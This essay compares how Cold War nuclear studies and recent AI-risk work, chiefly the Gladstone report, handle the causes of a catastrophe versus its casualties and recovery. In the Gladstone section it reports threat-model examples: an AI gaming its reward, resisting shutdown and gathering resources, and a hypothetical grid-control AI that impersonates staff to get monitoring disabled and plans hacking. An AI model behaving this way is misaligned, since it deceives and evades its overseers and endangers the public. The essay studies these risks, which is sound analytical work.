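# Causes, casualties and recovery in security studies of AI catastrophe since 2022

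## What it means to analyse a catastrophe's causes or its consequences

Since 2022, governments, think tanks and research organisations have published risk assessments, primers for policymakers, written scenarios, crisis exercises and emergency response plans on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Most of this work belongs to security studies, the field concerned with war, terrorism and other threats to states and their populations. During the Cold War, analysts in this field calculated how many people a nuclear war would kill, what survivors would face and how long a country would need to recover. It is much less clear whether the newer studies examine these consequences for an AI catastrophe, or only how one might start and how likely it is.

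Mechanism analysis is the study of how a catastrophe could come about and how likely it is. Consequence analysis is the study of the deaths and damage a catastrophe would cause, its aftermath and the recovery. A document can contain both, but neither kind of analysis substitutes for the other.

### The example of a dam

Dam failure is a convenient example because dam engineers analyse causes and consequences separately. The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes in the western states. According to its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), its engineers begin by writing out a "potential failure mode", a sequence of events from normal operation to an uncontrolled release of the reservoir. In one sample, water seeps through fractured granite where the dam meets the valley side. When the reservoir reaches a critical height, the seepage starts to scour soil from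 the base of the dam and carry it off through the cracks. The hollows this leaves join up, attempts to intervene fail, the downstream face unravels and the crest gives way.

The engineers then cut the story into events and estimate a probability for each:

$$P(E_1E_2\dots E_n)=P(E_1)\times P(E_2\mid E_1)\times\dots\times P(E_n\mid E_{n-1}\dots E_1)$$

Here $E_1$ is the trigger, such as a high reservoir, and each later factor is the probability of the next step given all the earlier ones. The product is the yearly probability of failure by that route. Historical failure rates are a rough check on such estimates. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Comparison of Failure Modes from Risk Assessment and Historical Data* lists 99 failures in 296,919 dam-years (a dam-year is one dam standing for one year) in the western United States, or about one failure per 3,000 dam-years.

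This mechanism analysis doesn't show who would drown. To estimate that, engineers also need to know how many people live in the flood's path, how much warning they get, how deep and fast the water is when it arrives, and what share of people die in floods of that kind, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* (2019). The Bureau bases its fatality rates on about 60 past floods, and the rates vary mainly with warning time and the intensity of the flow (depth multiplied by velocity).

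The cause of a disaster and its death toll can be only loosely connected, as two dam failures from the same guide show. Teton Dam in Idaho failed around noon on 5 June 1976, during the first filling of its reservoir, after internal erosion breached the embankment. About 300 million cubic metres of water escaped in about six hours. The flood killed eleven people and swept away 120 of the 154 homes in Wilford, 8.4 miles downstream. St. Francis Dam in California failed around midnight on 12 March 1928, when weak rock on one side of the valley slid. It released less than a sixth as much water but killed about 420 of the roughly 3,000 people in its path, and some counts exceed 600.

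Much of the difference in deaths was due to warning. People at Teton Dam saw it failing, a radio station broadcast from the site, and more than 30,000 residents left. Below St. Francis Dam most people were asleep, and the dam tender died in the flood before alerting anyone. An engineer could not have worked out either death toll just from knowing everything about the soil and rock at both sites.

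Only six of the eleven people who died at Teton drowned; three had heart attacks and two died of gunshot wounds, one of them accidental. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) separates such cases into direct consequences, which follow immediately from the event, and indirect ones, which come about through knock-on effects and later decisions. It warns that the indirect effects may be larger and last longer. A complete consequence analysis of a dam failure would therefore also cover where the evacuees slept, when the farms produced again and how many years the valley took to rebuild. The Bureau's guide concentrates instead on loss of life, because the Bureau and the US Army Corps of Engineers decide which dams to repair mainly by the risk to life.

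### Six questions and what counts as an answer

The engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave this division of labour a general form. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. They wrote risk as a set of triplets,

$$R=\{(s_i,p_i,x_i)\},\quad i=1,2,\dots,N$$

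where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ a measure of the damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses the same three questions in its short definition of risk. Mechanism analysis supplies $s$ and $p$, and consequence analysis supplies $x$.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence". Suppose one failure would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, while another would kill ten and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100. Both products are 0.1 deaths a year, but the two failures call for different preparations. They also allowed the damage, $x$, to have several dimensions, because losing lives differs from losing property. Thirty years later, DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) also separated kinds of harm. It used six categories, including loss of life,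 social displacement and psychological distress, and its analysts judged it infeasible to add them into one score.

For catastrophes on the scale at issue with AI, it helps to divide $x$ by what a government or a survivor would need to know. Together with the scenario and its probability, that gives six questions to put to any study:

1. Pathway: by what steps does the catastrophe come about?
2. Likelihood: how probable is it, and over what period?
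3. Deaths and injuries: how many people does it kill or hurt?
4. Damage to infrastructure and government: what stops working, and for how long?
5. Conditions for survivors: how do people find food, power, medical care and order in the aftermath, meaning the weeks to years after the event?
6. Recovery: when do population, production and government return to a stated level?

Questions 1 and 2 belong to mechanism analysis and the other four to consequence analysis.

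Answers to these questions vary widely in quality. The most useful is a number or a range with its assumptions stated, even if it is imprecise. The Bureau of Reclamation advises its analysts to choose a reasonable best estimate with a suitably broad range around it, because a decision about long-term safety depends more on the magnitude of the loss than on the exact figure. A model is also an answer, and in one respect a better one, because other people can change its inputs. The Army Corps of Engineers' LifeSim, for example, simulates how people, traffic and floodwater move across a map and counts the people caught in the water.

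A described condition is weaker but still usable. An emergency planner could begin work from "several kinds of critical infrastructure are out of service for months", even though it includes no death toll. A bare adjective such as "devastating" doesn't help the planner, because it only repeats that the harm is large, which "catastrophe" already implies. Two readers can agree that an event would be devastating while one imagines ten thousand dead and the other a billion.

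### Catastrophic, existential and "doom"

The US Congress defined the largest harms in law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code (2022) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes, with AI listed under "emerging technologies". Congress also distinguished mechanism from consequence by requiring an assessment that estimated the likelihood of each threat separately from its potential consequences.

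The definition of "catastrophic" sets no threshold, so "significantly" can be read in many ways. Others have tried to set one, which at least gives readers a specific figure to dispute. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a threshold from the literature on climate and health: a mass-mortality event that kills 25 per cent of the population (about 80 million people in the United States or 2 billion worldwide).

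The word "existential" raises a different problem. Many authors use it more broadly than the Act does, counting a permanent loss of human control over the future as existential even if people survive. The definition affects which of the six questions remain to be answered. Extinction by definition means that everyone dies, so there are eventually no survivors whose conditions or recovery could be studied. If people survive without control over the future, it is still an open question how many there are, what they eat and whether they could ever regain control, and a study that only labels the outcome "existential" answers none of this.

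The term p(doom), which AI researchers and executives use for their personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, has the same ambiguity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The article lists estimates from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (10 to 25 per cent for a "catastrophic outcome"), Elon Musk (about 20 per cent) and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.99 per cent). Readers can't tell whether the three disagree unless they know that all of them had the same outcome and period in mind.

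Sometimes the outcome is explicit. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the statement and defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction alone, although it then shortens Hubinger's decade to "by 2030". *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, by the mathematician Gowers (2026), is more careful and specifies extinction caused by AI before discussing any probability. The essay can therefore calculate that cutting that probability by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation depends on the outcome being the death of everyone alive, a little over eight billion people, so it could not be done for "doom" in the looser sense.

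Critics more often attack the probability than the outcome. The economics columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the figure as a made-up number, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone giving such estimates is "just making a wild guess". Kaplan and Garrick provide a reply. They define probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge and recommend it for rare events that have no track record. This defends giving a number, but it does not make any particular number well founded. Even a perfectly calibrated p(doom) would answer only question 2. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to communicate a risk, and p(doom) lacks two of the three parts of their triplet unless the person giving the estimate adds them.

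### Weaponization and loss of control

Writers on AI catastrophe usually divide the pathways to it into weaponization and loss of control, which Axios describes as the two broad paths that experts worry about. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass harm, for example by designing a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is hard or impossible. In the usual account, such a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Some versions add recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable successors faster than people can understand them.

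A terrorist using an AI model and an AI system outside human control might each release the same pathogen or disable the same power grid, and much of the consequence analysis would then be identical. An analyst could borrow it from existing work on pandemics or blackouts without settling which pathway is more likely. The aftermath may differ, however, because an AI system outside human control may still be active while survivors try to recover. DHS restricted its 2011 assessment to events with a distinct beginning and end, so a lasting loss of control might not have qualified.

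"Loss of control" also has two meanings. Some authors use it for a pathway, something that happens before the harm. For those who define existential risk broadly, it can be the final outcome. In the sense defined above, it is a pathway. A study that traces how an AI system escapes its developers and ends there has answered question 1, but it has not established what happens to people afterwards.

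### Limits of the comparison

Press releases, abstracts and excerpts can support a claim about what a study includes, but not about what it omits. For example, confirming that a study contains no death toll requires reading the whole text, including the appendices, because authors often put casualty tables in an annex and leave them out of the summary.

Outside researchers cannot read classified work. For the 2011 DHS assessment, analysts compared 23 kinds of event by frequency and consequences, with low, high and best estimates where they had the data, but DHS classified the full results. The public overview describes technological accidents such as dam failures as having the potential to cause "extensive fatalities" but gives no figure. A reader of only that overview might conclude that nobody had estimated one. Governments may likewise hold casualty estimates for AI catastrophes that no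 outsider has seen, so findings about published studies cannot be extended to classified work.

Leaving consequences out of a study doesn't show that its authors thought them unimportant or impossible to estimate. Much security research is contract work, and the sponsor decides what to pay for. DHS commissioned RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) through a task order, under an arrangement in which the department and the researchers agree on discrete tasks. The 2022 Act that led to the study called for estimates of each threat's consequences, "where reasonably feasible and credible". A primer on how AI systems go wrong may have been written without any such instruction.

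## What Cold War studies of nuclear war calculated

Cold War analysts usually assumed that the war had already started. They chose a number of warheads and a list of targets, and left others to judge how likely such an attack was. Their best studies contain a good deal about deaths, damage, survivors and recovery. They could start from data on two bombed Japanese cities, hundreds of weapons tests and a census.

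### From an assumed attack to a death toll

In 1959 a congressional subcommittee asked government experts what would happen if an enemy dropped 263 nuclear bombs on 70 American cities and 154 military bases. The bombs had a combined yield of 1,446 megatons, equal to 1.446 billion tons of TNT. According to Time, the civil defence office estimated that the attack would kill 23 million people outright and fatally injure another 25.9 million. A further 7.3 million would have non-fatal blast and burn injuries, and 12.7 million would receive harmful doses of radiation.

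To get from a list of bombs to figures like these, analysts laid the effects of each explosion over a map of where people lived. RAND (1952), then working mostly for the US Air Force, was already doing this with census data in a paper on hydrogen bombs. The usual yardstick was peak overpressure, the amount by which the blast wave briefly exceeds normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). Casualty records from Hiroshima gave the share of people who died at each pressure. The count of prompt deaths is then a sum over zones:

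$$D=\sum_i N_i\,f(p_i)$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people in zone $i$, $p_i$ the overpressure there and $f(p_i)$ the share it kills.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) calculates the effects of a nuclear attack on Detroit. The office, which advised Congress on science and technology, produced the study at the request of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. In the scenario, a one-megaton weapon explodes at ground level, at night and without warning.

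| Peak overpressure | People in the zone | Share killed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 psi | 70,000 | nearly all | 70,000 |
| 5 to 12 psi | 250,000 | about half | 130,000 |
| 2 to 5 psi | 400,000 | 5 per cent | 20,000 |
| 1 to 2 psi | 600,000 | none | 0 |

The total is 220,000 dead and more than 400,000 injured. If the same weapon explodes high above the city, the damaging pressure reaches further and the deaths rise to about 470,000. The height of the explosion, which the attacker chooses and the analyst has to guess, can therefore more than double the estimated deaths before fallout is counted.

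Fallout comes mainly from explosions near the ground, which suck up soil and drop it downwind as radioactive dust. Its dose rate falls off quickly, roughly as

$$R(t)=R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

where $R_1$ is the rate one hour after the explosion and $t$ is the time in hours. After seven hours the rate is about a tenth of $R_1$, and after two days about a hundredth. What matters most, then, is where people spend the first days. Suppose the dose outdoors adds up to 3,000 rems, when about 450 kills half the people who receive it. A house that keeps out two thirds of the radiation leaves its occupants with 1,000 rems, and nearly all of them die. A shelter that cuts the dose to a fortieth leaves 75, and nearly all of them live. An essay from the Hoover Institution credits Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, with showing that simple civil defence could cut casualties by orders of magnitude.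 The arithmetic allows that for fallout, provided that people reach the shelters and stay inside.

The same map showed which factories, refineries, power stations, hospitals and grain stores would survive. Analysts could compare these with the number of survivors to estimate whether there would be enough food, fuel and medical care. This last step was much cruder than the earlier ones, because analysts could predict fairly well from overpressure whether a hospital would be standing, but not whether its staff would come to work or anyone would deliver diesel for its generator.

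### Kahn's table of postwar states

RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) also covered the later steps. Kahn led the study, which examined shelters, long-term fallout and what RAND called economic recuperation. RAND wanted to know whether non-military defense could give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation.

Kahn developed the argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by dividing the United States into two countries. The "A country" was the 50 to 100 largest cities, and the "B country" was the smaller cities, towns and farmland. An enemy could destroy the A country with far fewer weapons than it would need to destroy both. Kahn thought the B country could survive on its own and rebuild the A country in about ten years.

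The book also has a table titled "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which pairs numbers of dead with years of economic recovery. Six of its seven rows are:

| Dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so roughly one in nine survive in the last row. The blog essay *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a partisan defence of Kahn, reads the table as a warning. It argues that sparing cities in a war is worth a great deal of effort, because recovery times differ a hundredfold depending on how badly the cities suffer. This reading fits the table's title, since Kahn wanted readers to see that two terrible outcomes could still be very different.

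The table is weaker as a calculation. In each of the first four rows above, recovery takes exactly one year for every two million dead. An economic model would be unlikely to produce such an even pattern, and the rows look like rounded judgements that Kahn drew from more detailed work on particular attacks. Kahn was fairly open about the limits. In passages collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), he concedes that the results of large missile attacks cannot be predicted mathematically, but argues that only numbers can convey even an intuition accurately. He also used words such as "might" and "about" to keep the figures from looking too certain.

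### What economists knew about recovery

Jack Hirshleifer's *Disaster and Recovery* (1963), written at RAND, gave estimates of recovery a firmer basis by studying past disasters, including Russia after the 1917 revolution and Germany and Japan after the Second World War. A later paper added the Black Death. Hirshleifer found that societies had often recovered from enormous losses faster than people expected. Where recovery stalled, governments had caused much of the trouble by printing money, freezing prices or seizing crops until farmers and traders stopped selling. West Germany's output, for example, rose sharply after the currency reform of 1948, though its factories and workers were much the same as the month before.

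Sidney Winter's *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963) asked what the surviving workers and plant could produce at most. Survivors live at first on stocks of food, fuel and spare parts. They have to get production back up to the level of their needs before those stocks run out. In symbols,

$$S_0+\int_0^t\big(q(u)-c(u)\big)\,du\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every } t$$

where $S_0$ is the initial stock, $q$ is production and $c$ is the consumption that keeps people alive and at work. If the left side falls below zero at any point, people begin to die of shortages, and output may then fall further because there are fewer workers.

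Suppose that survivors have enough stored food for nine months, and that farms and mills start at once at 40 per cent of need and improve steadily. The survivors then have 30 months to reach self-sufficiency before their stores run out. If production first stops for six months, while people wait out fallout and officials argue over who owns the grain, they have only ten months after it restarts, even though the land, the tractors and the death toll from the attack are the same.

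Government research on that early period continued for decades. Brown (1968), in *Emergency Mobilization for Postattack Reorganization*, studied for the Office of Civil Defense how surviving institutions might restart, and Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, reviewed the field for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The agency also had a computer simulation of the post-attack economy. Its builders warned that it could not predict details such as the exact level of national output 20 years after an attack. The right-hand column of Kahn's table consists of predictions of this kind, expressed as dates.

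### What has to hold for 20 million deaths to mean ten years

Kahn's row of 20 million dead and ten years requires, first, some figure for the output that survives. If the attack halves it, and recovery means a return to the prewar level, the economy has to grow at a rate $g$ such that

$$0.5\,(1+g)^{10}=1$$

An economy that loses half its output must grow about 7 per cent a year to recover in ten years. If it spends the first three years reorganising without any growth, it must grow more than 10 per cent a year for the remaining seven. If only a quarter of output survives, it must grow about 15 per cent a year, starting immediately. At a more ordinary 4 per cent, recovering from a loss of half takes almost 18 years.

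Seven per cent was ambitious but not absurd. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. Germany had occupied territory with about 40 per cent of the Soviet population and industry. But the Soviet government kept functioning and had years to move factories east. A nuclear attack could do its damage in an afternoon and might also destroy the government.

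*On Thermonuclear War* lists seven optimistic assumptions behind its recovery estimates: the political environment is favourable; people survive the first weeks and make initial repairs; the economy keeps its momentum; people clear specific bottlenecks; "bourgeois" virtues such as thrift and hard work survive; officials adopt workable postwar standards, for example for contaminated food; and nothing the analysts have neglected turns out to matter.

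The third of these, economic momentum, seems the weakest. An analyst can count machine tools, estimate how many are usable, and test a fallout shelter. Momentum depends on whether a surviving factory owner expects payment, whether a bank in a smaller city honours a deposit in a destroyed one, and whether people obey whoever claims to be in charge. Hirshleifer's history suggests that such things determine how fast an economy recovers, and Winter's condition explains why a delay of a few months can be fatal, but neither provides a way to predict them. The last assumption was also bolder than it may have looked in 1960.

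### The worldwide effects study of 1975

The National Research Council examined neglected effects of nuclear war in *Long-Term Worldwide Effects of Multiple Nuclear-Weapons Detonations* (1975), a study requested by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its committee assumed explosions totalling 10,000 megatons and looked at what would happen years later and far from the targets. It left out conditions inside the warring countries and the economic and political response elsewhere.

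Nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In its most striking result, the committee estimated that the northern hemisphere could lose 30 to 70 per cent of its ozone and the southern hemisphere 20 to 40 per cent, with recovery over several years. It also compared the dust that explosions would throw up with the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and expected only modest cooling. It did not calculate how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate, which later turned out to be the important omission.

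### The attack cases of 1979

According to *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a review that covers obstacles such as epidemics and economic breakdown, four official bodies had independently returned to the subject of recovery by the end of the 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment produced the broadest study, which analyzed four cases for both the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Attack | Immediate deaths |
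|---|---|
| A single large city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles | 1 to 5 million |
| Nuclear forces ("counterforce") | 1 to 20 million |
| A wide range of military and economic targets | 20 to 160 million |

The ranges are wide because the analysts varied conditions nobody could know in advance, such as the height of the explosions, the wind, and how many people had taken shelter or left the cities. The office had already seen how narrower assumptions could affect the results. In the mid-1970s, the Senate committee had asked it to check Defense Department estimates of deaths from a limited attack. According to *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* in Physics Today, the estimates were surprisingly low, and the office concluded that some of the assumptions behind them were unreasonable. When the department recalculated, its estimates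 increased several-fold.

The table gives twenty million deaths as both the worst result of an attack on nuclear forces and the best result of a general attack, but the prospects of recovery are completely different. The Office of Technology Assessment expected enormous losses from an attack on nuclear forces but thought that economic viability "would not be at issue", because fallout kills people without destroying factories. The main task would be to end the disruption. The Office was unsure whether the economy would recover at all from a general attack. It thought that even a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances, but the survivors would have to organise themselves, and they would be disproportionately rural and short of key skills. If the immediate deaths were at the low end, tens of millions more people might die later because the economy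 could not support them.

Kahn's table has a serious problem because it has no column for damage to industry and government. The same death toll can go with at least two recovery times, depending on that damage.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave no date for recovery from the general attack, but one of its principal findings was that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after the war ended. To make those conditions concrete, it commissioned *Charlottesville* (Randall, 1979), a journalist's short story about a small Virginia city after an all-out exchange. No bomb falls on the city. Refugees crowd in, fallout keeps people indoors, and officials have to ration food and fuel and find beds for strangers in private homes. The story describes conditions for survivors in more detail than any table in the study, but it is fiction, and it assumes that social order survives. The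 office noted that it leaves out both martial law and a collapse into anarchy.

### Fire, social breakdown and climate

The standard calculation scaled up casualties from blast, but fire scales differently. Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel (1986) built what they described, in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, as the first tools for such calculations outside the largely classified world. They ran both the overpressure method and a second one, which assumed that fires would merge over an area much larger than that of the worst blast damage and kill most of the people inside it. In the same volume, the physicist Theodore Postol estimated that such fires could kill two to four times as many people as the government's method predicted. Analysts left fire out because it depends on the weather, building materials and what is in the buildings. But leaving it out treats its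 extra deaths as zero, which is hard to defend for a city.

A paper for the Cato Institute argued that analysts had greatly understated the damage, because a count of surviving buildings misses the links that a complex industrial society depends on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* similarly argues that in today's economies, even a limited nuclear exchange could cause food, water and power supplies to fail far from any explosion. Both arguments are plausible, but neither provides an estimate of deaths.

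Kahn's recovery times, the ozone study and the four attack cases all predate research on how smoke from a nuclear war could cool the climate. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would fill the air with smoke. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon and three colleagues calculated that the smoke could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents in summer, an effect they called nuclear winter. More detailed models soon predicted milder cooling, though still enough to ruin harvests.

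The Office of Technology Assessment said that the effects it could not calculate were at least as important as those it could, and that even its calculations were very uncertain. Kahn argued that analysis without numbers can mislead just as badly as analysis with them. The two positions are compatible as long as readers treat a death toll as covering only the causes included in the calculation. The toll isn't always a minimum, because analysts sometimes overestimated deaths, for example by assuming that nobody would take shelter.

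### Official studies since 2021

In 2021 Congress authorised a new study of the atmospheric effects of nuclear war other than fallout (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), examines four scenarios, ranging from a single detonation to large exchanges. The committee traces a causal chain from what can burn at the targets, through how it burns, how high the smoke rises and how long it stays up, to the effects on climate, ecosystems and societies.

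The National Academies found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage, and errors can multiply from one stage to the next. If five successive factors were each off by a factor of two in the same direction, the final result would be 32 times too high or too low. The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch, the committee also called for more work on the whole range of possible outcomes and less on extreme cases.

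*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites a 2022 projection by Xia and colleagues that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a war, depending on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere and how people manage the remaining food. The 2026 paper itself examines the ultraviolet danger that had worried the 1975 committee. In some cases it finds more than 75,000 extra deaths, but in a severe scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, it projects about 17,000 fewer deaths from skin cancer worldwide over a century. When the paper accounts for famine, that reduction shrinks to about 1,100, because far fewer people survive to develop the disease. Estimating each effect separately, as if the population stayed the same size, would miss this.

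Toon now thinks that indirect deaths could far exceed direct ones. According to CISAC's announcement of an October 2026 lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. The announcement describes deaths from explosions as relatively easy to compute and environmental deaths as difficult to predict. The Office of Technology Assessment had found much the same in 1979.

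The United Nations has begun a broader study. Its General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a scientific panel. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel will examine the physical effects and societal consequences of a nuclear war, from local to planetary scale, over the "days, weeks and decades" that follow. This includes effects on public health, agriculture and the world economy. The panel will also study radiation, which the National Academies' study did not. According to the United Nations, the panel has 21 members, and the last comparable UN study dates from 1988. The panel's report is due in 2027.

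## The Gladstone report and think-tank primers for policymakers

The sponsors of the nuclear studies wanted to know what an attack would do to a country. When the US State Department turned to AI, it was still deciding whether to add it to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation handled. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could help it decide. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract.

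Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote *Defense in Depth*, an action plan for the US State Department dated 26 February 2024. They worked on it for 13 months and spoke to more than 200 people from cloud companies, AI safety organisations, the leading AI developers and the American, British and Canadian governments. The report was "government-commissioned", as headlines said, but its conclusions are Gladstone's own. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the authors are responsible for the contents, and their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government.

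The plan addresses weaponization and loss of control. Harris and colleagues fear, for example, that a foreign state could steal an American model and use it against the United States. They connect loss of control with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. Their recommendations form five "lines of effort":

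1. Interim safeguards over one to three years, including an observatory to monitor AI development and controls on the supply of advanced chips.
2. Preparedness, through training for officials, a system of warning signs and contingency plans.
3. Federal money for technical safety research and for safety standards.
4. A regulatory agency that licenses AI development, with civil and criminal liability for harm.
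5. Safeguards in international law, an international agency to verify them, and joint supply controls with allies.

Only the second is mainly about what happens once something has gone wrong, although the fourth also includes emergency powers.

### The six questions applied to Gladstone

Gladstone's work is most detailed on pathways to catastrophe. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a 128-page companion volume, lists six forms of weaponization, from mass cyberattacks to AI-designed pathogens. It also explains step by step how control might fail. Developers can only train a system towards something measurable, such as a score, which stands in for what they want. When OpenAI trained a model to play a boat-racing game for points, the boat learned to circle in an enclosed area and smash into objects that earned points, without finishing the race.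 A far more capable system could exploit its measure of success in the same way in the real world. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

An annex illustrates this with a scenario about the electricity grid. An AI system is set to minimize the gap between supply and demand on the two interconnections that carry most of North America's power. It does well in simulation, but once in use it finds that the gap is most reliably zero when nobody consumes any electricity. It prepares to overload parts of the grid while impersonating senior staff by email to get junior workers to switch off the circuit breakers and monitoring. If that fails, it plans to create hacking programs to look for other weaknesses. The scenario ends before the power goes out anywhere, with the system still refining dozens of further strategies.

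The authors say they left the details open because a fully accurate scenario would need deep expertise in grid security, and because a system more intelligent than its opponents would probably choose a strategy that no planner had foreseen. This is a fair point about the attack, but it applies much less to the blackout. If the power is off for three weeks, hospitals need fuel for their generators and cities need working water pumps, whatever caused the failure. An analyst could start by assuming the blackout, as the nuclear analysts did with an attack.

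The full report includes estimates of the odds that AI would lead to "global and irreversible effects". Gladstone asked technical sources for these odds, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, according to Krietzberg's article for TheStreet, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. One of the Harris brothers later said that the team had asked only five to ten people.

It is also unclear what they were estimating. In *On the Gladstone Report*, a section-by-section review, Mowshowitz (2024) notes that the question concerned 2024 alone and that an election can also have global and irreversible effects. Using Anthropic's threshold of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, Mowshowitz finds the low end of the range reasonable, but thinks the same numbers would be "crazy high" as a yearly probability of human extinction.

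The executive summary gives no figure for deaths, injuries, damage or recovery. It describes the consequences as "potentially devastating" and the worst cases as "extreme". Krietzberg reviewed the full report, which has 247 pages by TIME's count, and Mowshowitz went through it section by section. Both repeat its probabilities, and Mowshowitz discusses its computing thresholds at length, but neither mentions an estimate of casualties or recovery. They would probably have mentioned one, since it would have been the most quotable number in the document, but the report may still contain one. The companion survey's table of contents has no heading for casualties, aftermath or recovery.

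The nearest thing to a measure of severity is the comparison with weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The summary describes "WMD-like" risks, and the survey describes "WMD-level" ones that could plausibly arrive within four years. This gives some sense of scale, but the category covers a very wide range. The nuclear attacks in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study alone ranged from 200,000 immediate deaths to 160 million. Planners also need to know what kind of damage to prepare for. A pathogen leaves power stations intact, while a cyberattack on the grid might kill few people on the first day and many more in the following month.

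### The breakout timeline

The plan includes a calculated length of time, the "AI breakout timeline", which Harris and colleagues define as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, an AI system equal to the current state of the art. Nuclear non-proliferation experts use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country needs to make enough material for a bomb. In Gladstone's example, regulators aim for a timeline of 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, to train the equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

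A simplified version of the calculation divides the work by the speed at which the actor can do it:

$$T=\frac{C}{n\,r\,u}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, $n$ the number of chips, $r$ the rated speed of each chip and $u$ the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of $2.1\times10^{25}$ operations for GPT-4. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, is rated at roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the chips reach 40 per cent of that speed, training takes 18 months with about 1,100 of them and one month with about 20,000. A regulator who wants 18 months of delay therefore has to keep other actors from assembling more than about 1,100 such chips.

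Better algorithms shorten the timeline without any new hardware. If they halve $C$, the same 1,100 chips need only nine months. According to TIME, the Gladstone report warned that continued improvement in algorithms could eventually make it impractical to contain advanced AI by controlling computing power, and suggested that a new agency could consider blocking the publication of research on more efficient algorithms.

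The full report also gives example licensing tiers. According to Mowshowitz, the strictest starts at $10^{25}$ operations and covers models that Gladstone considered too risky to develop at that point. It would have included GPT-4, which was already on sale. Mowshowitz thought this unreasonable without much stronger evidence and would not have set an outright ban below $10^{27}$. A commenter writing as one of the report's authors replied that all the numbers illustrated how to calculate consistent thresholds and were not recommendations. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw training above any threshold.

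A breakout timeline differs from a casualty estimate because its formula doesn't account for what the finished system does. The result is 18 months whether the actor wants to write spam or design a pathogen. In the dam example, the timeline corresponds most closely to warning time, which is only one of the things an engineer needs to estimate deaths. Eighteen months is also a generous estimate of warning time, because the government may not notice when training begins.

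### What the contingency plans would cover

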